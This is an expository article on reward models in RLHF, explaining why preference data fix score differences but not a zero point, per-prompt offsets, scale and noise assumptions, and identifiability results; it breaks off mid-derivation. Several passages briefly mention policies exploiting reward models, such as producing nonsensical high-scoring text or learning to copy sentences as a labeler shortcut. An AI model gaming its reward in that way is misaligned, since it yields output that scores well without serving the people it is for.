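# Why reward model scores have no fixed zero point: the unidentified additive constant, comparisons between reward models, and reward centring

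## What is a reward model, and where do its scores come from?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Companies use these scores to train language models, in a procedure usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model typically learns from comparisons in which a person looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. These comparisons provide information about how far apart two scores should be, but not about where zero is. The lack of a fixed zero causes much of the trouble people have in interpreting, comparing and combining reward scores.

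### Prompts, responses and choices

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to any prompt x. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation is called a policy, and researchers also call a language model in training a policy.

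To improve a policy, its developers need to measure how good its responses are. A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but no such program exists for most of what people ask a chatbot. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe a student asking how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology and a new deadline, while another suggests telling the professor only that you were busy. Nobody can write a rule that scores these two responses, but most people can say which is better.

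Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried asking people to grade responses, but people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained numbers. In tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as grades (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). The team showed labelers four responses at a time and asked for the best, since judging four takes little more effort than judging two once a person has read the prompt. People still often disagreed. On two of the tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on the other.

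Later projects collected rankings. Labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. Many of these pairs share a response, and a reward model would overfit if they were scattered through the training data, so OpenAI kept all the pairs from one prompt in a single batch.

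The judge can also be a language model. Many teams now give a model instructions, a prompt and two responses, and ask it to choose between them. For both human and model judges, the usual training record contains a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Some annotators also record how strongly they prefer one response, but teams most commonly discard that information and keep only which response was preferred.

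### From choices to scores

Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every item i a positive strength pᵢ, and item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). An item three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four. For reward models, the items are responses, and the strength of a response is the exponential of its score, exp(r(x, y)). Put that into the formula, divide top and bottom by the numerator, and the result is

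P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.269 at −1, 0.5 at 0, 0.731 at 1 and 0.953 at 3. The values at −1 and 1 sum to 1, as they must if one of the two responses has to win.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that would explain the element of chance in the Bradley-Terry formula. Every response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to that value and then picks whichever response has the higher total. If the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. If it follows a bell curve, the result is a rival model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone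 published in 1927. Annotators probably don't follow either model exactly, but Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well.

Training then means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) for each pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. Each pair therefore contributes

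loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the network currently gives the chosen response in a pair a score of 2 and the rejected response a score of 1, the difference is 1. The model's probability for the person's choice is then σ(1) = 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313, using the natural logarithm. If the person had chosen the other response, the probability would have been 0.269 and the loss 1.313. A network that gives every response the same score has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, on each pair, so an average loss well below 0.693 on new data means the network has learned something about what people prefer.

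Each training step changes the network's parameters to raise the chosen score and lower the rejected one. The push on each score has size 1 − σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), which in the example is 0.269 up for the chosen score and 0.269 down for the rejected one. The push shrinks as the chosen score rises relative to the rejected one, so pairs that the network already ranks correctly and confidently have little effect on it. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, describes this as an implicit form of hard-example mining.

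### The network behind the number

Most reward models start out as language models. The last layer of a language model takes the hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far, and converts it into a probability for every possible next token. Engineers remove that layer and attach a much smaller one, a linear head, which converts the hidden state h at the last token of the response into a single number:

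r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b.

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a single number that the head adds to every score. Ziegler and colleagues put a randomly initialised head on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They trained on the human data for only one pass to avoid overfitting, and Lambert says a single pass is still the most common practice. The networks have since grown, and Roitman puts their range at roughly 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

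The original Bradley-Terry model estimated a separate strength for every competitor, which still works where competitors are few and matches many. Sun and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two language models. It had ranked 130 models on more than 1.7 million votes, or over 26,000 matches per model. In reward modelling with two responses per prompt, each response is compared only once, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons, too few to estimate N separate strengths. A reward model instead uses a network that learns which features of a text go with winning, so it can score responses nobody has compared. Sports analysts do something similar when they rate a new team by its line-up or funding before it has played a match.

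### What people do with the score

The main use is policy training. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. With nothing to hold it back, the policy can end up producing text that scores very well and makes no sense. So developers add a cost for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model from which training started. The full objective is to find the policy π that maximises

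E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))].

The first term is the average score when prompts come from the training set and the policy generates the responses. In the second term, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for each prompt is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used this penalty to keep the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their experiments on writing style, the labelers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

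A reward model can also improve responses without further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to one prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Teams also use reward models to filter data, dropping examples that score below some cut-off before the next round of training. During a training run, they track the average score to see whether the policy is still improving, though a higher score does not always mean better responses. When Ziegler and colleagues let the policy move further from its starting point, its scores rose but its text became less natural.

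Best-of-n sampling requires only that a reward model rank responses to the same prompt correctly, while filtering with a fixed cut-off compares scores across many prompts. A reward model that works well for one use may not work well for another. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well reward models pick out good responses, strongly predicted their performance in best-of-n sampling. For policy training, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, because the details of the training setup also mattered.

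### From 1952 to the present

The mathematics is much older than language models. Ernst Zermelo wrote the formula down in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) recounts. In *Paired Comparisons*, a later review of the field, Bradley singles out the formula's early use in food technology, marketing research and sport.

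In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to large pretrained language models. People chose among four responses, so the loss had four exponentials in its denominator. With only two responses, it becomes the Bradley-Terry loss. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the new model's story continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising was harder, and even with 60,000 comparisons the policy mainly learned to copy whole sentences from the article. The researchers suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned that shortcut as well as the labelers' preferences.

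Learned scores are now used alongside rule-checked rewards, where a program tests whether a mathematical answer matches or a piece of code runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task checkable whenever possible, because a program takes almost no compute, returns the same score every time and is harder for the policy to exploit. Most open-ended helpfulness can't be checked this way, and the guide still recommends a learned reward for it. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes combining three kinds of reward. Rules give precise signals, but only for what they can express. Learned outcome reward models give steady, efficient scores but are easier to exploit. Generative reward models, which are language models that judge a response by writing an evaluation of it, are harder to exploit but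 noisier.

Some developers have gone further and dropped the scalar head altogether. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing it with a generative judge that uses written rubrics, with the policy itself acting as the judge. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative judges generalised better than Bradley-Terry models. But Lambert says generative judges tend to do worse on reward-model benchmarks. It is not settled which approach is better, and the benchmarks may measure something other than what helps in training.

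Some recent systems still use pairwise comparison but no longer use a scalar head. In the RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also from Nvidia, a generative judge compares every pair of responses that the policy writes to a prompt. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a generative judge that compares each response with a fixed reference. StepFun trained that judge on preference pairs, with a log-sigmoid loss much like the one above.

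Suppose a reward model scores a response 3.7. If another response to the same prompt scores 2.7, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. If the other response scores 5.7 instead, the chance is 12%. Adding 100 to all three scores changes neither percentage. Roitman notes that a score on its own has no probabilistic meaning.

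## Why does adding a constant leave every preference probability unchanged?

The Bradley-Terry formula uses two scores only through their difference, and subtracting one score from another removes any constant that both contain. To prove this, take a reward model r and build another, r′, by adding the same number c to every score, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c. For any prompt x and any two responses to it, r′ gives the probability

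P′(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂))

= σ([r(x, y₁) + c] − [r(x, y₂) + c])

= σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

= P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x).

In the earlier example, scores of 2 and 1 gave a probability of 0.731. Adding a constant c, called a global offset, to both scores doesn't change this. With c = 100, the scores become 102 and 101, but the difference is still 1, so the probability and the training loss stay the same. The original and shifted models have the same loss on every pair, so no amount of preference data can distinguish them.

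### A separate constant for every prompt

The proof never needed c to be the same for all prompts. It needed only that both responses in a pair receive the same addition. If people compare only responses to the same prompt, c can therefore be replaced by a prompt offset C(x), which may take a different value for each prompt:

[r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this cancellation to show that the two reward functions have equal log-likelihoods on any such dataset.

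Suppose a reward model scores two limericks written for one prompt 2 and 1, and two answers to a tax question also 2 and 1. If we add 100 to both limerick scores and subtract 7 from both tax scores, the limericks score 102 and 101, the tax answers score −5 and −6, and the better response in each pair is still preferred with probability 0.731. But the better limerick and the better tax answer, which had equal scores, are now 107 apart. A prompt offset preserves the order only among responses to the same prompt, whereas a global offset preserves the order of all the scores a model gives.

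An addition that depends on the response does not cancel. If a reward model adds a bonus B(x, y) for length, the difference B(x, y₁) − B(x, y₂) remains in the formula and changes the predicted probability whenever the two responses get different bonuses. Preference data can therefore provide evidence against a length bonus, but not against a bonus given equally to every reply to a tax question, since that bonus cancels when two replies to the same question are compared.

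More data of the same kind won't help, because C(x) cancels in every new pair too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a paper on correcting biases in reward models, notes that the ambiguity does not depend on sample size. If people instead compared a response to prompt x₁ with a response to prompt x₂, C(x₁) − C(x₂) would remain in the formula, and their choices would provide information about that difference. Comparisons are usually restricted to a single prompt, but Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason for this restriction.

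### Rankings have the same freedom

Labelers who rank several responses provide more information than labelers who pick one of two, but they don't provide a zero point. The usual model of rankings is called Plackett-Luce, and it treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best of K responses, then the best of the K − 1 that remain, and so on. At each stage the probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its score. The probability of the ranking y₁, y₂, …, y_K, from best to worst, is therefore

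P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K | x) = ∏ₖ [exp(r(x, yₖ)) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r(x, yⱼ))],

where k runs from 1 to K. With K = 2 this is the Bradley-Terry formula. For three responses with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probability that a labeler ranks them in that order is

e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

Adding C(x) to every score multiplies each numerator by exp(C(x)), because exp(r + C(x)) = exp(C(x)) · exp(r). It also multiplies every term in each denominator by exp(C(x)), so the factor cancels. This happens at every stage, so the probability of every possible ranking stays the same. The choice of the best of four that Ziegler and colleagues asked for is just the first stage, so its probabilities don't change either.

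*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model, gives this proof for its Lemma 1. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and the lemma states that equivalent reward functions produce the same distribution over preferences. They describe this as a long-known property of Plackett-Luce models.

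### What the comparisons do fix

For a pair of responses that people have compared, adding the same constant to both scores is the only change that preserves the preference probability. The logistic function σ is strictly increasing, so each probability corresponds to exactly one score difference, which can be recovered from the log odds: if p = σ(d), then d = log(p / (1 − p)). For example, a probability of 0.731 corresponds to a score difference of about 1.

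Suppose, then, that r and r′ give the same probability for every compared pair. Their differences agree on each pair, so r′(i) − r′(j) = r(i) − r(j) whenever someone has compared responses i and j. Rearranging gives

r′(i) − r(i) = r′(j) − r(j).

The two models' scores differ by the same amount for response i as for response j. If someone has also compared j with k, the scores differ by that amount for k too, and so on along any chain of comparisons. If no chain connects two responses, the difference between the models' scores can vary from one response to the other.

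We can draw the responses as a graph, with a dot for each response and a line between any two that someone has compared. A connected component is a dot together with every dot that can be reached from it along the lines. By the argument above, r and r′ differ by one constant on each component. By the earlier cancellation, any choice of those constants gives the same probabilities for the compared pairs, so the number of free constants equals the number of components. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey of the field by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), therefore defines identifiability relative to a particular comparison graph.

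Suppose responses A, B and C answer one prompt, and labelers have compared A with B and B with C. Responses D, E, F and G answer another prompt, and labelers have compared D with E and F with G. The graph of comparisons has three components: A–B–C, D–E and F–G. If the response named first wins each comparison with probability 0.731, then A, B and C could score 2, 1 and 0, or 12, 11 and 10. Either way, A scores 2 more than C, so the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, although nobody has compared them. D and E could score 1 and 0 while F and G score 51 and 50, or −8 and −9. The data don't show whether D is better than F, even though both answer the same prompt.

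Comparing E with F would join two components and leave two free constants, one for each prompt. If C were also compared with D, only one constant, shared by all the scores, would remain. Comparing A with C would not reduce the number of constants, because a chain of comparisons already connects them.

Same-prompt comparisons don't link the scores of responses to different prompts, so they leave at least one free constant per prompt. They leave exactly one if they connect all the responses to each prompt, as a full ranking does. At the other extreme, every response appears in only one pair, and each pair has its own free constant. A dataset of 10,000 such pairs has 20,000 scores and 10,000 free constants.

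*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) compares the scores to voltages in an electrical circuit. Each line in the comparison graph is a wire, and the current through it depends on the voltage difference between its ends. Raising every voltage by the same amount therefore leaves every current unchanged. Because only score differences are identified, the paper measures an estimate's error by how far its score differences are from the true ones.

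The circuit also roughly indicates how accurately data can estimate a difference. Han and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with the effective resistance between two items, which is the resistance of a single wire that could replace the whole network between them. If each comparison is a wire of resistance 1, the chain from A through B to C has resistance 2. Adding one direct comparison of A with C lowers the effective resistance between them to 2/3. So a comparison can make the estimates more precise even if it removes no free constant.

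### Shared parameters tie some of the constants together

The count of one constant per component assumes that each score can move independently of the others. A reward model can't move them that way, because a single set of network parameters produces all its scores. Suppose some entries of the network's hidden state, g(x), depend only on the prompt, while others, k(x, y), also depend on the response. The linear head then computes

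r(x, y) = u · g(x) + v · k(x, y) + b,

and the difference between two responses to the same prompt is

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = v · (k(x, y₁) − k(x, y₂)).

Every pair in the dataset helps to determine the same weights v. Enough varied pairs fix v, and therefore the difference between the scores of D and F, even though no labeler compared them. This leaves one free constant per prompt instead of many. It assumes that whatever makes responses good in other pairs also makes D or F good.

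The weights u and the number b don't appear in the difference, so the comparisons don't determine them. Shared parameters may limit which prompt offsets the network can produce, but all the offsets it can produce fit the data equally well. In a real network, training also changes the hidden state, so g and k are less cleanly separated, but the network can still add any function of the prompt it can compute.

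Sun and colleagues proved that, under smoothness conditions, the score differences of a neural reward model approach the true differences as the number of comparisons grows. They describe this as recovering the true reward up to an additive constant. Referring to a single constant is correct here because their analysis allows the two texts in a comparison to come from different prompts. If the two texts in every comparison share a prompt, the constant can vary from prompt to prompt.

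### Some preferences have no scores at all

The argument so far assumes that some set of scores produces the preference probabilities. No set of scores can do this when the preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each with probability 0.731, then each winner must score 1 more than its loser. Rock would therefore have to score 3 more than itself, which is impossible.

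Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives the general condition. Write ℓ(i, j) for the log odds that i beats j. On a connected graph, scores exist if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle:

ℓ(i₁, i₂) + ℓ(i₂, i₃) + … + ℓ(i_K, i₁) = 0.

If scores exist, each term is a difference r(i) − r(j), so the log odds around a closed loop sum to zero because every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Conversely, if the log odds around every loop sum to zero, we can give any one response a score of 0 and score each other response by adding up the log odds along a path from it to the first. Two paths can't give different totals, because going out along one and back along the other would make a loop whose log odds didn't sum to zero. The resulting scores reproduce every probability, and any other starting score would have worked as well as 0.

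A cycle can fail this test even when most people prefer the better response in every pair. In Xing's example, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but people notice some differences more easily than others. With the example's small free parameter set to 0.1, the log odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C, which give probabilities of 52.5%, 52.5% and 62.2%. The log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5 instead of zero, so no scores fit exactly. Training still finds the closest fit, which is roughly 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. This fit ranks B above A because B has such a large lead over C. Even though the fit is inexact, adding the same constant to all three scores leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on their differences.

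Xing looked for such cycles in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 language models. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the weighted, squared log odds unexplained, where sampling noise alone would leave about 2.5% (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half wins weakened the result to p = 0.06. The votes also pool many prompts and many voters, which can create cycles even if each voter is consistent. The misfit is small, at a few thousandths of a bit per vote, so scores still describe these votes well.

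Most reward-model datasets consist of disjoint pairs, which contain no loops, so they can't reveal a preference cycle. Some set of scores always fits their probabilities, however inconsistent the labelers would be if asked about more pairs. Each new comparison either joins two unconnected groups of responses, which removes a free constant, or closes a loop, which tests whether any set of scores fits all the probabilities.

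Real datasets record choices rather than probabilities, so a response can win every comparison it enters. Raising its score then always lowers the loss, and the best estimate is infinite. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, restate a condition that Ford published in 1957. Finite estimates exist only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A pair that one person has judged once fails this condition. Adding a penalty on large scores, as Fang and colleagues suggest, makes the estimates finite.

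### Strengths, and how statisticians choose a zero

The model's original form uses strengths instead of scores, and multiplying both strengths by the same number leaves the preference probability unchanged. For example, 3 / (3 + 1) and 300 / (300 + 100) both equal 0.75. A strength is the exponential of a score, so adding c to every score multiplies every strength by exp(c), which leaves every probability unchanged. Multiplying the scores themselves changes their scale, which does alter the probabilities.

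Statisticians remove the freedom by adopting a convention. For an item that beats its rival three times in four, the common conventions give these numbers:

| Convention | Strengths | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths sum to 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | −0.288 and −1.386 |
| The rival's strength is 1, so its score is 0 | 3 and 1 | 1.099 and 0 |
| Scores sum to 0 | 1.732 and 0.577 | 0.549 and −0.549 |

The scores differ by 1.099 in every row. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper made the strengths sum to 1, while BradleyTerry2, a package for the statistical language R, sets one reference item's score to 0. Wu and colleagues recommend making the scores sum to 0 because this minimises the total variance of the estimates. With a reference item, any error in estimating that item carries over to all the others, so a reference with few comparisons makes every score look uncertain.

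A single condition is enough to fix the additive constant only if the comparison graph is connected. Otherwise, as *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) points out, each connected component needs its own condition. A reward model trained on same-prompt comparisons therefore needs at least one condition for every prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't include any.

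## What else do preference comparisons leave open besides the constant?

Fixing all those constants would still leave the size of one unit of score undecided. The Bradley-Terry formula is a special case of

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(k · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))),

where k measures how reliably labelers pick the higher-scoring response. At k = 0 they choose at random, and as k grows they come close to never making a mistake. If we double k and halve every score, the product k · r stays the same, and so does every probability. Comparisons therefore identify only k · r, up to the additive constants. The standard formula gets round this by convention, setting k = 1.

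### A unit made of labelling noise

Suppose two answers differ in quality by 1 on some true scale. Careful labelers with k = 2 pick the better answer 88% of the time, because σ(2) = 0.881. Hurried labelers with k = 0.5 pick it 62% of the time. A reward model trained with k = 1 must put the scores 2 apart to match the careful labelers and 0.5 apart to match the hurried ones, a fourfold difference for the same two answers. A score difference therefore measures the difference in quality relative to the noise in the labels. The standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.81, so a score difference of 1 is a little over half a standard deviation of that noise.

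You can't tell from preference labels alone whether the labelers are skilled or the responses differ widely in quality. Sun and colleagues consider a case where the true quality of responses to a prompt follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The share of correct labels then depends only on the product k · s, where k measures the labelers' skill. The share is about 67% when the product is 1 and 84% when it is about 3.2, whether the increase comes from k or from s.

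Xing points out that a near-even vote can mean either that the responses are about equally good or that one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. Bradley-Terry training gives a small score gap in both cases. If differences in quality are equally hard to notice in every pair, only the scale of the scores changes. If the difficulty varies among pairs of responses to one prompt, it can produce the preference cycles described earlier, which are at least detectable in the data.

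Labelers' reliability may also vary between prompts but not within them. Suppose they judge limericks with k = 2 and tax answers with k = 0.5. Within each prompt, the log odds still sum to zero around every loop, so scores fit perfectly and no same-prompt comparison can reveal the difference in k. But the same difference in quality produces a score gap four times as large for limericks as for tax answers. The scale, like the offset, can therefore differ from prompt to prompt unless we assume that labelers are equally reliable on all of them.

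### When the labels never disagree

With k set to 1, repeated votes on a pair determine the score difference. But most datasets have only one vote per pair, and a large network may rank every training pair the way the labeler did, in which case statisticians call the data separable.

If the data are separable, meaning that some set of scores ranks every pair correctly, multiplying those scores by a number above 1 always lowers the loss. For a correctly ranked pair with a difference of 1, doubling the scores reduces the loss from 0.313 to 0.127, and multiplying them by ten reduces it to 0.00005. No set of scores therefore minimises the loss, just as none does when one response wins every comparison. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) notes this for logistic regression. It also applies to a reward model with a frozen hidden state and a trainable linear head, which is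 a logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states.

The growth is slow because the gradient on a pair's scores is close to e^(−d) once their difference d is large, so each further increase of 1 in d takes about 2.7 times as many training steps as the one before. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves the general version, in which the size of the weight vector grows with the logarithm of training time while its direction settles on the one that separates the pairs by the widest margin. After a while, extra training therefore mostly changes the scale of the scores.

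Scaling up a reward model's scores can make it look worse on new data without changing its ranking. If the model scores the rejected response in a held-out pair 1 point above the preferred one, tripling the scores raises the loss on that pair from 1.313 to 3.049.

In practice, the scale depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores. If we add (λ/2)d² to the loss for a single pair, the loss is lowest at a score difference d of about 3.4 when λ = 0.01 and about 5.2 when λ = 0.001. Reward models are commonly trained for a single pass over the data, which also limits how large the differences grow. Two teams could train on the same pairs and get the same rankings, but with scores on quite different scales.

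### The shape of the noise

The logistic function is itself an assumption. Under Thurstone's model, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in the difference, a preference probability of 73.1% corresponds to a score difference of 0.62, compared with 1 under the logistic model. No single multiplier converts one model's scores into the other's, because a 99.9% preference implies a gap 6.9 times as large as a 73.1% preference under logistic noise, but only 5.0 times as large under Gaussian noise. The ratio between the two models' score differences grows as preferences become more lopsided.

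Data could in principle distinguish Gaussian from logistic noise, because the score difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 73.1%, then A beats C 89.1% of the time under Gaussian noise and 88.1% under logistic noise. Telling those two figures apart would take thousands of votes on A against C.

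If a reward model gives each response its own amount of noise, preference comparisons no longer fix the scale of its scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every response. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give a preference probability of 76%, and so do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. They prove that no pairwise data can distinguish such models. Bradley-Terry avoids this problem only because it fixes the amount of noise in advance.

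What if we don't know the shape of the noise at all? It might seem that only the order of the scores would survive, but Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that much more does. Suppose a single unknown curve turns score differences into probabilities for all comparisons, and two sets of scores both fit. Then some increasing function m must convert one set's differences into the other's. Take three responses to one prompt, with a difference u between the first and second and v between the second and third. The difference between the first and third is u + v, so

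m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only increasing solutions have the form m(u) = a · u with a positive. If the possible responses are varied enough to supply such triples for all relevant values of u and v, the data fix the scores up to one multiplier and an offset for each prompt. This argument fails if the curve differs between pairs, as it does when some differences are harder to notice than others.

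Labelers' errors carry information about how much better one response is than another, because people make more errors when two responses are close in quality. A labeler who never errs picks the better response whether it is better by 0.01 or by 100. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit this labeler's choices, and so do 100, 1 and 0, or any other scores in the same order.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

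Whether any of this matters depends on what the scores are for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a precise test. Write f(R) for the data that a reward function R would produce, given unlimited samples, and g(R) for whatever we want to compute from R, such as a policy. The data source suffices for the use if

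f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all reward functions R₁ and R₂. If two rewards produce the same data, they must also produce the same result. We then don't need to know which of them is the true one.

Their results concern agents that act over many steps. An agent in state s takes action a, arrives in state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A trajectory is an endless sequence of such steps, and a fragment is a finite piece of one. The return G is the sum of the rewards after multiplying the reward at step t (counting from zero) by γᵗ, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1.

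One way of changing the reward matters especially. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero for states in which the task has ended. Potential shaping replaces the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over two steps, from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)). The Φ(s₁) terms cancel, as do the terms for every intermediate state of a longer fragment, so the return over n steps changes by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). For an endless trajectory, γⁿ shrinks to zero, and the return changes only by −Φ(s₀).

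Skalse and colleagues then prove what different kinds of comparison determine, assuming unlimited data and, for the noisy comparisons, logistic noise with a known k:

- Noisy comparisons between all possible fragments determine the reward of every step that can occur, including its zero point and scale (Theorem 3.8).
- Noisy comparisons between whole trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping in which Φ has the same value at every starting state. Rewards for steps the agent can never reach also stay free (Theorem 3.9).
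- Noiseless choices between lotteries over whole trajectories leave the same freedom as Theorem 3.9, plus a positive multiplier (Theorem 3.12).

Choices between lotteries can recover the relative sizes of score differences even when labellers make no errors. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a 40% chance of A with C otherwise, then B's score lies 40% of the way from C's to A's. This fixes the ratios between score differences but not the unit.

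### Why fragments fix a zero and whole trajectories do not

The proof of Theorem 3.8 compares a one-step fragment with an empty one, which in effect serves as the reference response. The empty fragment has a return of 0 by definition, so people prefer the single step with probability σ(k · R(s, a, s′)). Taking the log odds and dividing by k gives the reward.

Comparing fragments of unequal length can reveal a constant even when neither fragment is empty. If we add c to the reward for every step and γ = 0.9, a one-step fragment gains c and a three-step fragment gains c(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 2.71c, so the difference between them shifts by 1.71c. With c = 1 and k = 1, people who had been evenly split would now choose the longer fragment 85% of the time.

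With γ = 0.9, adding a constant c to every step's reward gives two endless trajectories the same extra return, c / (1 − γ) = 10c, which cancels when people compare them. This addition is equivalent to potential shaping with Φ = −10c everywhere. If tasks can end early, trajectories of different lengths gain different totals from the constant, so it no longer cancels. The constant can then also change how an agent behaves.

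Theorem 3.9 covers comparisons between trajectories that start in different states, so Φ must be the same at all starting states. Two responses to the same prompt start from the same state s₀, so both returns change by −Φ(s₀), which cancels whatever its value. If all comparisons are of this kind, Φ can differ between starting states, and each starting state has its own free constant.

For a language model, we can treat the prompt x as the starting state and the whole response as a single action that ends the task. Φ is zero after the response, so shaping changes the score to r(x, y) − Φ(x). This is the prompt offset from before, with C(x) = −Φ(x). A constant added for every token acts as a length bonus, so it doesn't cancel when two responses differ in length.

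### Does a reward model need only the right order?

Sun and colleagues argue that most of these questions about scale and shape don't matter. They reason that the purpose of a reward model is to find good responses, so its scores only need to rise whenever the true reward rises. Such a model would predict the wrong preference probabilities, but they hold that this wouldn't affect the result of optimisation.

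If they are right, reward models don't need the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers instead train an ordinary classifier to predict from one response whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's log odds as the score. They tested both methods in over 12,000 runs, with an existing reward model in place of human labelers. The classifiers generally selected better responses in best-of-500 sampling, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

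The argument is sound for best-of-n, because the highest score stays the highest under any increasing transformation, even one that differs from prompt to prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, also prove that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy is always optimal for best-of-n. But Sun and colleagues tested only best-of-n, partly because training a policy for each run would have taken too much compute.

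Training with a KL penalty uses more than the order. The policy that maximises the penalised objective, as Kallus and many others give it, is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). For two responses, this means

π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β).

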